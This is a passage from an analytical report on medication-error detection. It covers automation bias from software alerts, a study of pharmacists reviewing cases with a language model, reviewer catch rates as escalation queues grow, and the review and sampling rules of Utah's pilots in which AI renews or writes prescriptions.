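| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the misses. Students did worse with wrong alerts than with none, even though the drug reference was always available. The 77.8% may overstate the effect of a missing alert on its own, because the students also got a false alert in the same scenario. Each patient had one unsafe medicine, so a student who had just dealt with one warning might reasonably have stopped looking.

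These rates give a rough idea of how good alerts must be to help. If the software detects a share s of the errors, then

share missed = 8.3% × s + 77.8% × (1 − s)

This drops below the unaided 49.1% once s is above about 41%. With s at 95%, close to the share of past near misses that MEDIC flagged, users would miss 11.8% of errors. A third of those misses would come from the 5% of errors that the software did not flag. But the students used software that was wrong for half of the patients for whom it gave alerts. People who use more reliable software for months may check less, and would then miss more of the errors it fails to flag.

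Neither interruptions nor longer medicine lists changed the results. Pharmacists who blame interruptions could still be right, because one pause to calculate a dose is a mild test compared with a day behind a busy counter. The students were also inexperienced, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. But clinicians show automation bias too. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, they accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases.

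Students in the experiment also made 314 errors unrelated to the planned traps, mostly transcription slips. These included 94 wrong doses and 20 wrong frequencies, a combined rate of nearly 3% across 4,065 prescriptions. Pharmacy technicians should make fewer of these errors because they type directions all day.

### Pharmacists with a language model in Singapore

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested practicing pharmacists with a newer kind of help, a large language model. They wrote 40 fictional hospital cases from 16 specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors, adapted from errors in their own hospital's records. A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

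Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that is now well out of date. In a third arm, the model worked alone. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem, proposed an acceptable remedy and created no new risk.

| Errors correctly handled | Model alone | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model |
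|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| Serious errors | 52% | about 44% | 66% |
| Inappropriate dosage | – | 52% | 43% |

The combination did best overall, but the differences between the three arms were not statistically significant (P = 0.38). The result for serious errors is encouraging but uncertain. If each arm covered every serious error once, the pharmacists handled about 19 of the 29 with the model and 13 without it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

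The pharmacists did worse on dosage errors with the model than without it, and these errors are the closest to the ones that matter in prescription directions. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice differs between countries and that the model had no specially curated dosing guidelines. The pharmacists had their hospital's own protocols, so they could have corrected bad advice. With only six pharmacists, the drop could also be due to chance.

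The low scores of unaided pharmacists partly reflect the difficulty of the task. They had to judge whether each treatment suited a patient with several illnesses, which is much harder than comparing typed directions with the original. They had about 12 minutes for each case, which typically contained 13 medication orders, so they had less than a minute per order. Even so, every planted error resembled one that somebody had caught before, so the low scores are a reason not to treat a pharmacist's review as a guarantee.

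### Ignored alerts and crowded queues

Lyell's students followed most alerts, including the false ones, whereas working physicians often dismiss them. Ong and colleagues cite research in which physicians ignored or overrode as many as 95% of safety alerts. A high override rate can be appropriate, because if 95 alerts in 100 are irrelevant, a careful physician should override those 95. But the physician may then dismiss the other five out of habit.

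Prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* complained that excessive alerts distracted them, and some worried about relying too much on the software. The study calls the evidence on the best number of alerts weak.

Escalation can cause the same problem. Suppose a parser processes 10,000 directions and misreads 300. It escalates the least certain readings to a reviewer and releases the rest. If E is now the number of misreadings among the escalated directions and d the share of those that the reviewer catches, then

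errors let through = 300 − E × d

All inputs in the table below are illustrative. The parser's scores rank the most likely errors first, so each increase in escalation adds fewer misreadings to the queue than the last.

| Directions escalated | Misreadings among them | Let through if reviewers catch 95% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 180 | **129** | 138 | 165 | 192 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 240 | 72 | **84** | 120 | 156 |
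| 2,000 (20%) | 280 | 34 | 48 | **90** | 132 |
| 4,000 (40%) | 295 | 20 | 35 | 79 | **123** |

More escalation would always let fewer errors through if the catch rate stayed the same, but a longer queue leaves reviewers less time for each direction. If they have four hours for the whole batch, they can spend 29 seconds on each of 500 directions but less than four seconds on each of 4,000. The longer queue is also more monotonous, since only 7% of its readings are wrong, compared with 36% in the shorter one.

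The figures in bold show what would happen if the catch rate fell from 95% to 60% as the queue grew. Increasing escalations from 500 to 1,000 would cut the errors let through from 129 to 84. At 2,000 escalations, 90 errors would get through, and at 4,000 the number would be almost back to 129, with eight times as much work as at 500.

Escalating more prescriptions reduces the number of misreadings caught if the reviewer's catch rate falls by a larger factor than E, the number of misreadings in the queue, rises. Between 1,000 and 2,000 escalations, E rises from 240 to 280, so a reviewer who caught 90% before must still catch at least 77% for the change to help. Between 2,000 and 4,000, E rises by only 15, and even a small lapse in attention would outweigh that gain.

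Reviewers can also change correct readings to wrong ones. If they did this to 0.5% of the correct readings, they would add about four errors to the queue of 1,000 and 19 to the queue of 4,000. Pharmacists would later catch some of the errors in every row during verification, but they might catch fewer if they had just spent four hours clearing the queue.

How many prescriptions the software should send to human review depends on how the share of errors reviewers catch changes with their workload, which each pharmacy would have to measure for itself. It could add known errors to the review queue on busy and quiet days, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone fills the prescriptions.

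### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah is running two pilots in which AI decides whether to prescribe and escalates some cases to physicians. This is a different task from reading a prescription's directions, but the pilots provide some of the few public figures on escalation with real patients.

In the older program, which began in January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic renews about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment or handling controlled drugs. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

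Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the company's results for the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 cases, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
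| Escalate (280) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The AI escalated 28% of cases, and the physicians considered nearly a third of those escalations unnecessary. The service arranged telehealth appointments for patients whose cases it escalated, according to Human Progress. That rate of false alarms seems tolerable for a new system, and far better than that of the alerts that physicians override 95% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. But the AI can't distinguish the 87 unnecessary escalations from the other 193, so a looser threshold risks approving some of those 193 as well.

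Doctronic's 97% agreement figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals the first physicians approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. They disagreed with the first physician in about two-thirds of the cases they did review, so the physicians are an inconsistent standard for judging the AI.

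The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent blood test, they might not have known anything was missing. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who wrote in a medical journal that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Later figures suggest that the AI completed requests much less often than 72% of the time. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in state data obtained by journalists, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, or about a quarter. Some patients may have abandoned their requests or asked for a medicine the service doesn't cover, and the five-month percentages may exclude such requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If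 physicians reviewed all the completed renewals and no others, that is a little over 2%, close to the 22 in 720 (about 3%) in the earlier data.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit. A licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal at that stage, so the results applied to the AI and its reviewers together.

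Published accounts differ on when this full review ends. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the end after the first 250 patients, while the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts it after the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second rule is much stricter. Even if all 2,317 requests made in nine months had counted, at most nine classes could have reached 250.

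### Utah's acne pilot and the limits of sampling

In October 2026, Utah allowed a company called Nolla Health to go further. Its AI writes first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians separately review each prescription, and both must approve it before it reaches the patient.
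2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

If the true error rate is p and physicians review n randomly chosen cases, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last two columns assume 300 prescriptions a month, an invented figure.

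| True error rate | 100 cases | 500 cases | One month's 10% sample (30) | A year of samples (360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99% | 79% | over 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 26% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 3% | 30% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose an AI that was wrong once in 20 cases, but it would have little chance of exposing one that was wrong once in 1,000. When reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper 95% confidence limit), which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The same limit applies to serious adverse events, so a dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear before the third stage.

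The 95% agreement target is also an imprecise test with only 100 patients. An AI whose true agreement rate was 93% would pass about 29% of the time, while one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time.

These calculations assume that physicians recognize every error they review. If a physician who sees the AI's prescription first catches only 60% of its errors, the chance of detecting a 1% error rate in 100 cases falls from 63% to 45%. The first stage uses two physicians, who would together catch 84% of errors if they missed errors independently, but the later stages need only one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share de-identified cases with outside auditors, who could provide an independent check.

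The same agreement bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm. Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. A company that pays less when its errors harm patients has less reason to choose a cautious threshold.

Acne is a fairly low-risk condition for trying this. A pharmacy that sampled its parser's output in the same way could miss the most dangerous errors, because they involve a few uncommon drugs. If one direction in 1,000 were for methotrexate, a 10% random sample of 10,000 directions would include about one of the ten methotrexate directions, and checking the rest would add only about nine reviews.
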